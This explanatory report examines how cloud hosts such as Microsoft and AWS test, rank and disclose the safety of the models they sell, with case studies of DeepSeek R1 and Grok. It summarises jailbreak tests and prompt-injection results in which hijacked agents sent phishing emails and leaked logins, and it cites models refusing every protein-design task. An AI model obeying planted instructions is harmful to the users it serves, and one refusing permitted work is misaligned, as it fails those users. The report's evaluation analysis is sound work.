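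Fine-tuning can change how a model responds on subjects outside the training examples. Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples of computer code and then asked it to continue paragraphs from Wikipedia. Their test detected a change in the Wikipedia text more than half the time, even after a single pass through the examples. They did not measure safety, but the result is a reason to doubt that a model trained on a retailer's returns policy will refuse exactly the same requests as before. Whether it refuses more or fewer probably depends on the examples. Conversations in which staff always help the customer could make it more compliant, while examples of polite refusals could make it less so.

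### Tools and agents

HarmBench scores only what a model writes. A model that can use tools can also do harm through its actions. If the retailer lets its customer-service assistant issue refunds and look up addresses, the assistant could send one customer's address to another in a polite message. A dishonest customer could also write a complaint with a hidden instruction to approve a refund. A low attack success rate on HarmBench is weak evidence about either danger.

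Microsoft similarly argues in its 2026 transparency report that risk increasingly depends on how a system combines models and tools, what it has permission to do, what it remembers and how it links one action to the next. The company says governance based on evaluations of individual models is "less effective" at dealing with these interactions. It offers no measurement to support this, but the statement is notable because Microsoft itself ranks individual models by safety. The company has also released software that turns a customer's written rules for an agent into repeatable tests.

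If a chatbot refuses a harmless question, the user can rephrase it, but an agent that refuses one step may abandon the whole job. Weidener and colleagues cite a test in which three of six leading models refused every task when asked to operate protein-design software.

Willison notes that tool use is particularly vulnerable to differences between hosts, because developers train each model to request tools in a specific format and a host may implement that format wrongly. When an agent tested on one cloud runs on another, it may therefore choose the wrong tool or fail to use one.

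### What a score would have to state

A buyer can apply a safety score to a particular endpoint only by comparing the two configurations. For that, the publisher would have to state:

- the exact version of the model and the date of the test
- the host, the type of endpoint and the interface
- the numerical precision of the weights
- the system prompt, temperature, reasoning effort and number of attempts per prompt
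- every filter that was on, including the developer's, and its threshold
- any fine-tuning, and any tools the model could use

Microsoft states in its methodology for the safety scores whether its own filters were on, but gives no model version, test date, temperature or system prompt. A buyer therefore cannot tell whether a score describes the version now on sale, and cannot repeat the test under the same conditions.

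Microsoft describes its speed tests much more precisely than its safety tests. It gives the data centre's region and the length of the prompts and answers, and says it sends requests every hour for 14 days, making 336 runs. It also updates the speed figures periodically to match the latest configurations, but makes no such commitment for the safety scores.

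## What Microsoft reported about DeepSeek R1 and Grok

Microsoft publishes scores, but it sometimes also describes a model's safety in words on its catalogue page. On the pages for DeepSeek R1 and several versions of Grok, it told customers that the model was "less aligned" or "less safe" than others, but it still sold the models. Its announcements of the same models were milder and often left the finding out.

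### The launch of DeepSeek R1

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. Foley (2025), in *Microsoft makes DeepSeek R1 model available via Azure AI Foundry and GitHub*, noted that Microsoft had the model in its catalogues a few days later. Sharmichock (2025), in *DeepSeek R1*, dates its arrival in Foundry to 29 January. Warren (2025), in *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns*, reported for The Verge that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had pushed engineers to test and deploy R1 quickly, and that the turnaround was unusually fast for Azure.

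Microsoft wrote in its launch post, *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry*, that R1 had undergone "rigorous red teaming and safety evaluations", including automated tests of the model's behaviour and extensive security reviews. It gave no attack success rate and named no weaknesses. In March, Microsoft described the work of its code specialists and red teams on R1 but again did not report their findings. The safety leaderboard did not exist yet, so customers could not look up a score either.

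A fast review can still be good, since software can send a model thousands of prompts in a day. But without seeing the results, customers could not tell whether Microsoft had found no serious weaknesses or had found some and decided that its default filters would handle them.

Researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania soon found weaknesses in DeepSeek R1. They took 50 random prompts from HarmBench, the benchmark Microsoft later used for its safety score. For each prompt, a program searched for a jailbreak, which is a way of presenting a request that gets past a model's refusals. The researchers set the temperature to 0, used software to detect refusals and had people check the successful jailbreaks. The program found a jailbreak for all 50 prompts, and the test cost less than $50.

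The attack succeeded on all 50 prompts, which is enough to show that R1 resisted it very rarely. If R1 had resisted 6% of such requests, the chance of 50 successful attacks in a row would have been below 5%. The same attack succeeded on 26% of prompts for OpenAI's o1 and 36% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*. But Futurism's *DeepSeek failed every security test* pointed out that it also succeeded on 96% for Meta's Llama 3.1. That is 48 prompts out of 50, too close to R1's result to show a difference between the two models, and Azure and Bedrock were already selling Llama models.

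Cisco sells a product that tests models in a similar way, and in the same post it urged businesses to use third-party guardrails. It did not report testing R1 behind Microsoft's filters, so its result does not measure how often an attack would have worked on a Foundry customer who kept the default settings.

### The same model on Amazon Bedrock

R1 came to Bedrock on 30 January, a day after it came to Azure. At first, customers had to deploy it through Bedrock Marketplace or import it themselves. In March, AWS began offering it as a fully managed model and announced the change in *DeepSeek-R1 now available as a fully managed serverless model in Amazon Bedrock*. By then, thousands of customers had deployed R1 on Bedrock.

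AWS "strongly" recommended that customers add its guardrails and use its evaluation tools with R1. The tools could score answers automatically for accuracy, robustness and toxicity, or send them to human reviewers. AWS published no safety results of its own in the announcement and did not mention testing how R1 responds to harmful requests. In its demonstration, AWS asked R1 how a family should divide $5,000 of holiday savings between two accounts.

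The advice was sound, but AWS gave customers no reason to think that R1 needed guardrails more than any other model. Bedrock customers also had to create a guardrail and choose its filters themselves, whereas Foundry customers got filters by default. A company that ignored all the advice would probably have been better protected on Azure, even though neither host had published a result.

### Microsoft's warning about R1

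In June 2025 Microsoft added R1-0528, an updated version of the model. In *DeepSeek-R1-0528 is now available on Azure AI Foundry*, Naomi Moneypenny of Microsoft (2025) wrote that it had been through Azure's safety evaluations, but did not give the results. Moneypenny recommended filters and independent testing because "researchers" had found that the model scored lower than others on safety and jailbreak benchmarks, and about the same as the original R1. Customers could not tell from this whether Microsoft's own evaluation had found the same.

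Microsoft wrote in *DeepSeek-R1*, its catalogue page for the original model, that "Microsoft and external researchers" had found R1 "less aligned than other models". It explained that DeepSeek appeared to have done less to make the model's behaviour safe and appropriate. R1 was more likely to produce harmful content, and its reasoning could be more harmful than its final answer, so Microsoft suggested that customers consider hiding the reasoning from users.

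Microsoft last updated the page in December 2025 but did not date the warning, which may have been there from the start or been added months later. It gave no safety figures with the warning. The page lists 21 rows of DeepSeek's own results on tests of ability, but its "Safety evaluations" section says only that the provider has not supplied this information. Microsoft's page for the newer version, *DeepSeek-R1-0528* (2025), repeats the warning without changing the model name in it, so customers could not see what Microsoft had found about R1-0528 itself.

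On 30 September 2025, CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, but it still responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models.

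CAISI also tested whether agents would follow planted malicious instructions. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to do so as agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details. This weakness matters more than the jailbreak figure to a retailer whose assistant can issue refunds, but Microsoft's warning about R1 did not mention it.

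CAISI does not sell models, but it also has an interest in the results. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary used the results to declare that "American AI dominates". But political pressure is unlikely to explain a gap of 86 percentage points, especially since Cisco and Microsoft had reached similar conclusions about R1.

When CAISI later evaluated DeepSeek V4, it ran the model on cloud machines with the developer's recommended settings. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published science benchmark results to rule out the kind of hosting fault that had lowered gpt-oss's scores on Azure, according to NIST. Microsoft does not describe such a check for its safety scores.

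### Grok 4's delayed launch

Microsoft was more cautious with Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. Nadella had pushed to have Grok 3 on Azure in time for Microsoft's Build conference in May 2025. In July, the Grok chatbot posted pro-Hitler messages on X, Musk's social network, and a few days later Musk introduced Grok 4.

Warren reported in August that Microsoft had red-teamed Grok 4 throughout July, and that one unnamed source called some of the early reports "very ugly". Microsoft declined to give an attributable comment, but its later findings are consistent with that description. Microsoft usually offers new OpenAI models on the day of their release, but it prepared a private preview of Grok 4 for a handful of customers.

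In September, Microsoft opened Grok 4 to all Foundry customers, more than seven weeks after Musk introduced it. Microsoft wrote in the launch post that it had worked closely with xAI over the previous month and put the model through "a suite of safety tests and compliance checks". It warned that Grok 4 was "not a deploy and forget model" and promised to keep improving the model's safety and publish new scores. Microsoft did not say in the post that the tests had gone badly, and referred readers to the catalogue page for more about safety.

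In *Grok 4* (2025), Microsoft described the model as "less aligned" than the other directly sold models it had evaluated, with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety and jailbreak benchmarks. It added that Grok 4 might be more likely than other models to produce explicit content. This was more useful than the warning about R1 because Microsoft also published Grok 4's safety scores in the benchmark tab and on its chart of quality against safety, so buyers could see how large the gap was.

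The red teaming therefore seems to have delayed the sale. Microsoft did not publish results from before and after its work with xAI, so it is unclear whether the red teaming made the model safer.

### Two descriptions of Grok 4.1 Fast

Microsoft announced Grok 4.1 Fast on 27 February 2026 in *Grok 4.0 Goes GA in Microsoft Foundry and Grok 4.1 Fast Arrives* (Moneypenny, 2026). The post mentioned the model's safety evaluation but described the result more gently than *grok-4-1-fast-non-reasoning*, Microsoft's catalogue page for one of the model's two variants.

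| | Announcement | Catalogue page |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's finding | The model "may demonstrate increased risks" compared with others on Azure | The model is "less safe" than other directly sold models |
| Harms named | Explicit or potentially harmful content | Hate, sexual content, violence and glorification of self-harm; more successful jailbreaks |
| Filters and safety instructions | Customers "should" use them | Customers must use both, which "will probably not mitigate all the risks" |
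| The buyer's own evaluation | Encouraged | Customers "should" do it before using the model in production |

The word "may" makes the risk sound hypothetical, although Microsoft had already run the tests. The announcement also leaves out jailbreaks, which, according to the catalogue page, had "significantly higher" success rates than for other models. A manager who read only the announcement would have learned of some concern, but not that filters were compulsory or that Microsoft expected them to be insufficient.

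Microsoft also added a safety prompt, which customers cannot disable and must not try to bypass. Moneypenny did not publish the prompt's text or report how much it helped. The leaderboard's methodology does not give the system prompt, so it is unclear whether Microsoft used the safety prompt when measuring the published scores. If it did not, Grok 4.1 Fast may be somewhat safer in use than the scores suggest.

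Microsoft requires customers to use the filters but does not say whether it has removed the option to turn them off. The default filters cover the four kinds of content named on the catalogue page but not malicious code, which a jailbroken model might also provide. Microsoft warns that the model may produce harms the filters do not cover.

On the same catalogue page, Microsoft recommends the model for real-time chat and "customer support backends", so the retailer with the customer-service assistant is an intended customer. The price is also attractive. Microsoft charged $0.20 per million input tokens for Grok 4.1 Fast, compared with $5.50 for Grok 4 at its launch, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft adds Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry following cautious trials*.

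Grok 4.1 Fast went on sale as a public preview. Microsoft later made the non-reasoning variant generally available, with the "less safe" finding still on its page. Copilot Studio customers could easily have missed the finding, since Microsoft gave no safety results when it added the model there.

### Later versions of Grok

Microsoft repeated the finding for later models, though not in its announcements. *Grok 4.20 is now available in Microsoft Foundry* (Moneypenny, 2026), published on 8 April 2026, repeats xAI's description of the model as reliable and good at following instructions. The post mentions Foundry's safety controls but no adverse result. On the catalogue page, *grok-4-20-reasoning*, Microsoft calls the model "less safe" and requires the same safeguards as for Grok 4.1 Fast. Grok 4.20 has also become generally available.

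The contrast was sharper with Grok 4.3. According to Windows Report's *Microsoft Adds Grok 4.3 to Foundry for Enterprise AI Workflows*, Microsoft promoted the model as "production-ready" and emphasised Foundry's protections, including jailbreak detection and internal red teaming. In September 2026, Microsoft's catalogue page, *grok-4.3*, still listed the model as a preview and had the same "less safe" finding.

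Microsoft used almost identical wording for Grok 4.1 Fast, 4.20 and 4.3, describing each as less safe than "other models" it had evaluated and sold directly. They cannot all be the least safe model in that group, so Microsoft probably means that each did worse than models from other developers, but it does not say which ones. Microsoft also sells R1 directly, but the wording does not show whether R1 or Grok 4.3 is riskier, so a buyer choosing between them would have to compare their scores.

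Microsoft did not include the warning when it added Grok 4.6 to its catalogue in August 2026. That month, Microsoft's catalogue page *grok-4.6* gave no safety finding and did not require filters. It listed attempts to bypass the model's safety mechanisms as an unsupported use. Microsoft's announcement relied on the developer's benchmark results, all of which measured ability, and encouraged customers to run their own evaluations. GitHub (2026), which Microsoft owns, added Grok 4.6 to its Copilot coding assistant on 14 August and reported strong results in its internal coding tests.

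A buyer in August could not tell why Microsoft's page had no warning for Grok 4.6, and should not have read its absence as a good result. Microsoft had criticised four earlier versions and would have had good reason to announce an improvement, but did not announce one. FAR.AI's July test, in which Grok 4.5 did worst of four leading models, also gives little reason to expect a sudden improvement. Grok 4.6 may have done better in Microsoft's tests, but more likely Microsoft had not finished its evaluation or had not yet added the result to the page. It may also have stopped publishing such findings for new models.

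### Disclosure and the decision to sell

These cases are some of the best evidence that a host will publish bad news about models it sells. Microsoft earns money when customers use Grok, yet it told them plainly that the model was less safe than the alternatives. It could compare them because it had evaluated models from several developers. AWS gave its R1 customers good advice but no similar safety finding.

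The cases are weaker evidence that a host will refuse to sell a model. Microsoft delayed Grok 4, then released it with an adverse finding. It later made Grok 4.1 Fast generally available, even though it expected some risks to remain with the required safeguards. Microsoft has not published a score that would keep a model out of its catalogue. It may have privately rejected other models, so these launches do not prove that it would sell any model.

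There are reasonable arguments for selling a model with a warning. A company that uses Grok to sort internal engineering documents may face little risk from its weaknesses. Keeping R1 off Azure would have achieved little, because anyone could download it, and some customers would have run it without filters. The argument about availability is weaker for Grok 4. According to Tom's Hardware, only xAI and Oracle offered it when Microsoft began selling it, and Warren noted that Azure gave xAI direct access to Microsoft's business customers. Microsoft could have pressured xAI to make the model safer by refusing to sell it.

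A warning also helps only the customers who see it and can act on it. Microsoft could reach many more customers with almost no effort by including the catalogue page's wording in the announcement. The retailer would still have to test its assistant before launch. If it lacked the staff to do that, a model with published safety scores and no such warning would be a safer choice.

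## How a host's commercial interests could affect its evaluations

Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, whose models it tests and sells, and it also sells models of its own. It published bad results for Grok, but it is not known to own part of xAI. No known published study has tested whether such interests affect a host's safety rankings. Evidence from pollution audits, website seals and bond ratings suggests that they could, and a host could favour some models without falsifying any scores.

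### What hosts earn from the models they sell

A host earns money when customers use the models in its catalogue. Amazon (2026) reported that AWS had sales of $46.0 billion and an operating profit of $17.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Bedrock processed nearly 17 times as many tokens as a year earlier.

When a customer buys another firm's model through a cloud account, the cloud company keeps a fee. Some developers have come to depend on these sales. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* that Anthropic made about 44% of its revenue through cloud marketplaces between January and September 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Anthropic's fees to these sales partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026.

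A host can earn money from a model's faults. Microsoft, for example, may bill customers separately for content filtering, so it can earn extra revenue when an evaluation finds that a model needs filters.

All three hosts also compete with the developers whose models they sell. Google has Gemini, Amazon has Nova, and Microsoft has its Phi and MAI models. *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI* (Dotson, 2026) reports that Microsoft added MAI-Code-2, a model that writes software, in November 2026. On the same day, Microsoft made Decision-1.1 generally available. It built that model on Google's Gemma 4, so a host's "own" model may be partly a competitor's work.

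The hosts' largest interests are their stakes in other developers. Lichtenberg took the Anthropic figures below from the company's final prospectus and valued the shares at the $83 offer price. Haranas reported Amazon's planned investment in OpenAI. CentrumXP's *Microsoft wyjawia, ile zarobił na partnerstwie z OpenAI* reported Microsoft's stake and OpenAI's spending commitment.

| Host | Stakes in other developers | Spending those developers have promised the host |
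|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 27% of OpenAI, valued at $135 billion; some shares in Anthropic | OpenAI: a further $250 billion on Azure |
| Amazon | 14.6% of Anthropic, worth about $161 billion; $50 billion investment in OpenAI announced | Anthropic: at least $110 billion by April 2036 |
| Google | 13.4% of Anthropic, worth about $147 billion | Anthropic: at least $121.3 billion by July 2033 |

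The value given for Microsoft's stake dates from OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025, so the stake is probably worth more now. That month, Microsoft told investors it had "roughly 10Xed" its investment.

OpenAI is also one of Microsoft's largest sources of revenue. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that it brought in $10 billion in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total and more than Xbox did. CentrumXP reported a total of $24.1 billion for the previous financial year, or about $6 billion a quarter. Much of this revenue is probably rent for computing power rather than sales of OpenAI's models to Foundry customers. But the annual total also includes a share of OpenAI's revenue, so Microsoft benefits when OpenAI sells more.

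The stakes can also affect the hosts' reported profits. Microsoft's annual report records a net gain of $6.5 billion from its OpenAI investments in the year to June 2026, mostly from OpenAI's reorganisation, after a loss of $4.8 billion the year before. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* shows a gain of only $207 million for the following quarter. Amazon's accounts show that its private investments gained $62.9 billion from January to September 2026. Most of that came from its Anthropic stock, according to Lichtenberg. At the offer price, a 1% fall in Anthropic's shares would cost Amazon about $1.6 billion on paper.

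Amazon and Google cannot use these shares to control Anthropic, because all of them belong to a non-voting class that Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes as held mainly by "strategic business partners". But both companies still lose money when Anthropic does badly. Google also has some influence through its funding. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of that funding to revenue targets.

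In its prospectus, Anthropic describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as simultaneously investors, customers, distributors and competitors, and calls the resulting conflicts "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". It also warns that these companies could use what they learn about its business to improve their own products.

Competition authorities have studied these relationships too. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a January 2025 report by staff at the US Federal Trade Commission, examined Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. It found that the deals could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information unavailable to other firms. Lina Khan, who opened the inquiry as the commission's chair, said in November 2026 that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators,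 according to Lichtenberg. *AI Foundation Models* (2024), from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, warned that powerful firms could distort customers' choice of AI models. Both reports came out before Microsoft began ranking models by safety, so they show that hosts have a motive and an opportunity to bias a ranking, but not that any host has done so.

### Choosing the models and the benchmarks

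Microsoft gives priority on its leaderboard to models it sells directly, which it says it selects for their relevance to common uses. Whether a model gets a score therefore depends partly on how Microsoft sells it. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models directly, while Claude is a partner model, and Microsoft said in April 2026 that it had not evaluated Claude.

Claude models have done very well in independent rankings, including those of Stanford and FAR.AI. If Claude had a similarly good score in Foundry, some buyers who now choose an OpenAI or Microsoft model for its safety might choose Claude instead. A missing score can also protect a weak partner model, because buyers don't see how badly it would have done.

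Microsoft has good reason to prioritise testing the models it sells directly, since it sells them under its own terms and provides the support. The rule has not protected all of these models, which include Grok and DeepSeek R1. But it could still favour Microsoft, and the company could remove most of the doubt by testing the few partner models that many customers use.

The choice of benchmark gives a host another way to influence a ranking. Suppose a host's model and a competitor's are equally safe, and the host tries five independent benchmarks, each equally likely to favour either model. The chance that the host's model comes first on at least one is 1 − (1/2)^5, or about 97%. If the host publishes only that benchmark, the ranking will mislead even though the scores are correct. This can happen unintentionally, because a team may look harder for faults in a benchmark when its company's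 model does badly on it.

Microsoft's choice of HarmBench does not clearly serve its interests. Sending the prompts without attacks probably makes Grok look closer to the safest models than it is, which helps Microsoft sell Grok. But it also hides an advantage of OpenAI's models, which resisted attacks far better than Grok in FAR.AI's test. The copyright prompts probably make the largest models look worse, including some of OpenAI's. If Microsoft had chosen the test to favour OpenAI, it would probably have included attacks and left out copyright.

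A similar question applies to the quality index, which Microsoft plots against safety. One of the index's eight datasets is FrontierScience, a test that OpenAI released in December 2025. OpenAI discarded some questions that its own models had answered correctly, and said this probably made the test slightly harder for those models than for other firms' models. A host's connection to a benchmark is therefore worth disclosing, but a buyer cannot tell from the connection alone which model benefits.

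### Displaying results and delaying a launch

Buyers rarely read a whole leaderboard, so how a host presents its results matters. A host can show quality results first and put safety results a click away, or combine several rates in a way that suits one model. It can also put a bad finding on the catalogue page but leave it out of the announcement, as Microsoft did with some versions of Grok.

The leaderboard is also a sales tool, since a Foundry customer can deploy a model directly from its benchmark results. A host can still report those results honestly, but it would usually rather a customer choose a different model than none. A ranking serves that interest because some model always comes first. The host has less reason to tell the retailer with the customer-service assistant that none of the models is safe enough to issue refunds.

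If an untested partner model has no safety score, a buyer may assume that it is too new to have one, or that nobody found a problem. The words "not evaluated by Microsoft" next to the model's name would prevent both mistakes. Microsoft made that statement in a transparency note, which a buyer comparing models may never open.

A bad result can also delay a launch, which costs the host sales. Customers who want a new model may go to another cloud, particularly now that several clouds offer the leading models. Microsoft's delay of Grok 4 suggests that its tests can hold up a launch. But Microsoft has not published a pass mark, so its managers can weigh each result against the sales they expect to lose. They might delay a model with few customers longer than one from OpenAI, even if both had the same faults.

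### How to test for bias

A researcher could start by repeating the host's test and, for each model, subtracting the attack success rate they measure from the host's. A difference in one model may come from chance or from different settings. It would be a sign of bias if the differences were consistently higher or lower for models the host has a stake in than for the rest.

Suppose a host reports an average of 4% harmful answers for the models it owns or has invested in, and an outside test finds 6%. For the other models, the host reports 9% and the outside test finds 8%. The host's rate is 2 points lower than the outside test's for the first group and 1 point higher for the second, so its results favour the models it has a financial stake in by 3 points.

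The researcher would need more than a few models. With 400 prompts and true rates of around 10%, chance alone could produce a difference of about 4 points between two tests of the same model. Comparing ten models with ten others would reduce that margin to about 2 points, which is small enough to detect the 3-point bias in the example. Unreported versions and settings would add error, and Microsoft does not currently publish enough detail to rule that out.

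Repeating the test would not reveal bias in what the host chose to test or show. To check coverage, the researcher could see whether, among the most-used models in the catalogue, those the host sells directly are more likely to have scores than equally popular partner models. To check the choice of benchmark, the researcher could rank the same models on every suitable public benchmark and see whether the host's own models rank unusually high on the one it chose. To check for delays, the researcher could compare the time between the developer's release and the host's for models with similar test results.

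*Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2023) examined the search results that a panel of shoppers saw on Amazon, and found that Amazon's own brands appeared higher than similar products from other companies. The study covers Amazon's shop, not AWS, but its method would suit a cloud platform's model catalogue.

Changes in ownership would make a particularly good test. Microsoft and Google bought Anthropic shares in a private sale at the time of the November 2026 stock market launch. If Microsoft now begins to evaluate Claude, or describes it more favourably, researchers could compare how Microsoft treated Claude before and after the purchase with how it treated models whose ownership did not change. They would need to save copies of the leaderboard, because Microsoft updates it as new models and benchmarks become available.

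### Evidence from audits, seals and credit ratings

The best evidence that payment arrangements affect test results comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial that the researchers ran with the state's regulator. They randomly moved 233 of 473 plants to a new system in which the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

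Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, while repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a limit. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution. Because the trial changed several things at once, it does not show how much of the improvement came from the central fund rather than the random assignment or the repeat measurements.

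Hosts resemble the Gujarat auditors in that they earn money from the companies whose products they test, and buyers can't easily check the results. But a plant could replace a strict auditor, whereas Anthropic gets nearly half its revenue through the clouds and can't easily leave one over a bad score. Plants also faced penalties for breaking a legal limit, while a developer faces no comparable penalty for ranking low on a leaderboard. A developer therefore has less power than a plant had to demand a good result, and less need for one. The pressure on a host is more likely to come from its own sales targets and investments.

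When a trust seal is easy to get, the websites that carry it can be less trustworthy than those that don't. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (Benjamin Edelman, 2011) compared lists of certified websites with data from SiteAdvisor, a service that checked sites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. About 5.4% of the sites certified by TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of uncertified sites. Sites that needed to look honest sought the seal, and TRUSTe did too little to keep out those that weren't. Sites certified by BBBOnLine, a competitor with stricter checks, were slightly more trustworthy than average. Edelman also found that search engine advertisements led to unsafe sites more often than ordinary results did.

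The comparison with seals does not work for safety scores, because websites applied to TRUSTe for certification, while Microsoft decides which models to rank and its leaderboard shows which ones did badly. The comparison works better for general assurances such as "Microsoft has evaluated these models", which apply equally to a strong model and to Grok. A buyer who treats that assurance as a seal of approval could be misled in the same way as a shopper who trusted TRUSTe.

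Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), Jiang, Stanford and Xie studied 797 corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's charged the companies that issued the bonds throughout this period, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until 1974 and then switched to charging issuers. Before the switch, S&P rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. Afterwards the difference disappeared because S&P's ratings rose.

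S&P may have been too strict before, so its higher ratings were not necessarily wrong. But its ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or had weaker credit, where the temptation was greatest. If hosts behave similarly, any bias would be strongest for models that sell well and are only moderately safe, and a study that averaged over the whole catalogue could miss it.

Hosts differ from rating agencies in two ways. A credit rating depends partly on an analyst's judgement, while HarmBench's tools calculate a score by fixed rules, so a host has less room to adjust a result after the test. But S&P did not sell the bonds it rated. A host is more like a bank that rates bonds, sells them and owns part of the company that issued them.

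### Reasons to expect honest results

Reputation gives a host a strong reason to be honest. In its 2026 transparency report, Microsoft calls trust a "key adoption enabler", meaning that customers will use more AI if they trust it. A customer that learned Microsoft had hidden a known weakness might also reconsider its other business with Microsoft, such as email and data storage, which is worth far more to Microsoft than one model's sales.

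Large customers also sign long contracts. At the end of September 2026, Microsoft's commercial customers had signed contracts for $677 billion of services that it had yet to deliver. Such contracts had about 2.3 years left on average in June, so Microsoft must keep persuading customers to renew. A large part of the $677 billion probably comes from OpenAI's promise to spend $250 billion on Azure, which makes the total weaker evidence than it looks. However, OpenAI is one of the customers Microsoft most needs to keep, and Microsoft also evaluates its models.

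Selling many models also reduces a host's financial stake in any one of them. If a bad score sends a customer from Grok to an OpenAI model on Azure, Microsoft still earns money from the customer's usage. The same reasoning applies to AWS. Ruba Borno told Haranas that there "isn't one model to rule them all". Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects six to eight leading models of similar ability within two or three years and thinks most companies will use several, according to a Chinese report on Amazon's results (鲍, 2026).

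Owning a stake in a developer can give a cloud host a reason to favour that developer's models, even if usage fees do not. If customers move from Claude to an open-weight model on Bedrock, Amazon may earn similar fees, but its Anthropic shares could lose value. Microsoft likewise has more to lose from a bad finding about OpenAI than from one about xAI. Its warnings about Grok are therefore good evidence that it will criticise a supplier, but little evidence of how it would treat a company it partly owns.

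Microsoft is not known to have published a similar warning about an OpenAI model. This is weak evidence of bias, since OpenAI's recent models have done well in independent tests and may not have warranted one. One ordinary score would also do little to change the value of a company as large as OpenAI or Anthropic. A host would be more tempted to let its commercial interests affect an evaluation if it found a serious fault just before an important launch.

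S&P had a reputation to protect in 1974, and its ratings still rose. Reputation discourages misleading results only if buyers can discover them. A buyer whose chatbot insults a customer may blame the model, the filters or its own instructions, and can seldom trace the problem to a missing benchmark. Reputation would be a stronger safeguard if hosts published more of the evidence.

### Remedies

Hosts could begin by publishing the evidence behind each score, including the model's answer to every prompt, the judge's verdict and the test settings. Buyers could then leave out the copyright prompts or give more weight to fraud, and researchers could look for mistakes that favour one developer. The host should not publish working instructions for malware or weapons, but it could release the verdicts to everybody and share the dangerous answers with approved researchers. Publishing this evidence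 would not help with models the host chose not to test.

Outside researchers could repeat many of the tests cheaply. If a model answered each of HarmBench's 400 prompts with 500 tokens, the resulting 200,000 tokens would cost $2 at $10 per million, though judging the answers would cost more. Losing access is a bigger obstacle, because hosts watch for misuse and may close the account of a researcher who sends hundreds of requests for malware. Hosts would have to promise access to researchers who follow agreed rules and let them publish results the host dislikes.

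Repeat tests would probably be worthwhile even if researchers checked only a few models. The Gujarat regulator had engineers repeat only a sample of the measurements, and auditors could not be sure which ones. A host that expected similar checks would have a reason to be careful with all its scores.

Separate funding would go further, because the evaluator would no longer depend on the host's sales. Hosts could pay into a common fund according to their revenue, and an independent body could use it to hire evaluators and assign them to models. A contribution of only 0.01% of AWS's sales in the third quarter of 2026 would have raised $4.6 million in three months. The fund could probably pay for the staff and expert red teamers needed to evaluate many of the popular models.

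Getting hosts to join a voluntary fund for evaluations would be difficult. A host with a good reputation for testing might not want to pay for an evaluator that could contradict it, and a host that publishes no scores might prefer not to start. The fund would lack the power that the regulator in Gujarat had to impose the new system on plants. It would also have to stop its largest contributors from choosing the evaluators, or the conflict of interest would return.

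A shared specification could limit a host's freedom to pick a favourable test. Microsoft has joined the Appia Foundation, which works on shared conformity specifications for AI. These set out requirements and how to check whether a product or company meets them. If several hosts adopted the same specification before seeing the results, none could easily switch to a benchmark that suited its own models. Buyers could also compare results from different clouds.

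Companies that write a specification may set requirements they can easily meet. If the standard were low, many buyers would recognise a passing result but have little reason to trust it, as with the TRUSTe seal. People who do not sell models would therefore need to write the specification, and independent checkers would need to verify companies' claims to meet it. It would also need updating, because developers learn to pass a fixed test.

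Without waiting for anyone else, hosts could mark every untested model as untested and state next to each score whether they own part of the developer. A Foundry customer comparing GPT with Grok would then see that Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI. Disclosing ownership would not correct a biased result, but buyers would know which scores most need an independent check.

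## What procurement needs beyond safety scores

A flawed safety score does little harm if buyers ignore it, and no known study has isolated the effect of a cloud platform's safety ranking on what organisations buy. Surveys and interviews suggest that large companies care a lot about accuracy and security, but people who choose models struggle to interpret benchmark scores. Buyers also need information that a ranking can't give them, such as how often a model makes mistakes in their own work and what happens when the developer retires it.

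### Whether buyers rely on published scores

Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) surveyed 3,003 US business decision makers in July. At companies with at least 5,000 employees, 78% said accuracy and quality were very important when deciding whether to keep or change an AI platform. Security, privacy and data handling came next at 75%, then legal and compliance requirements at 73%. Total cost ranked eighth of twelve factors. The survey covered platforms such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT, and its results include no figure for safety rankings. Managers who rated security highly may have been thinking of stolen data rather than harmful answers.

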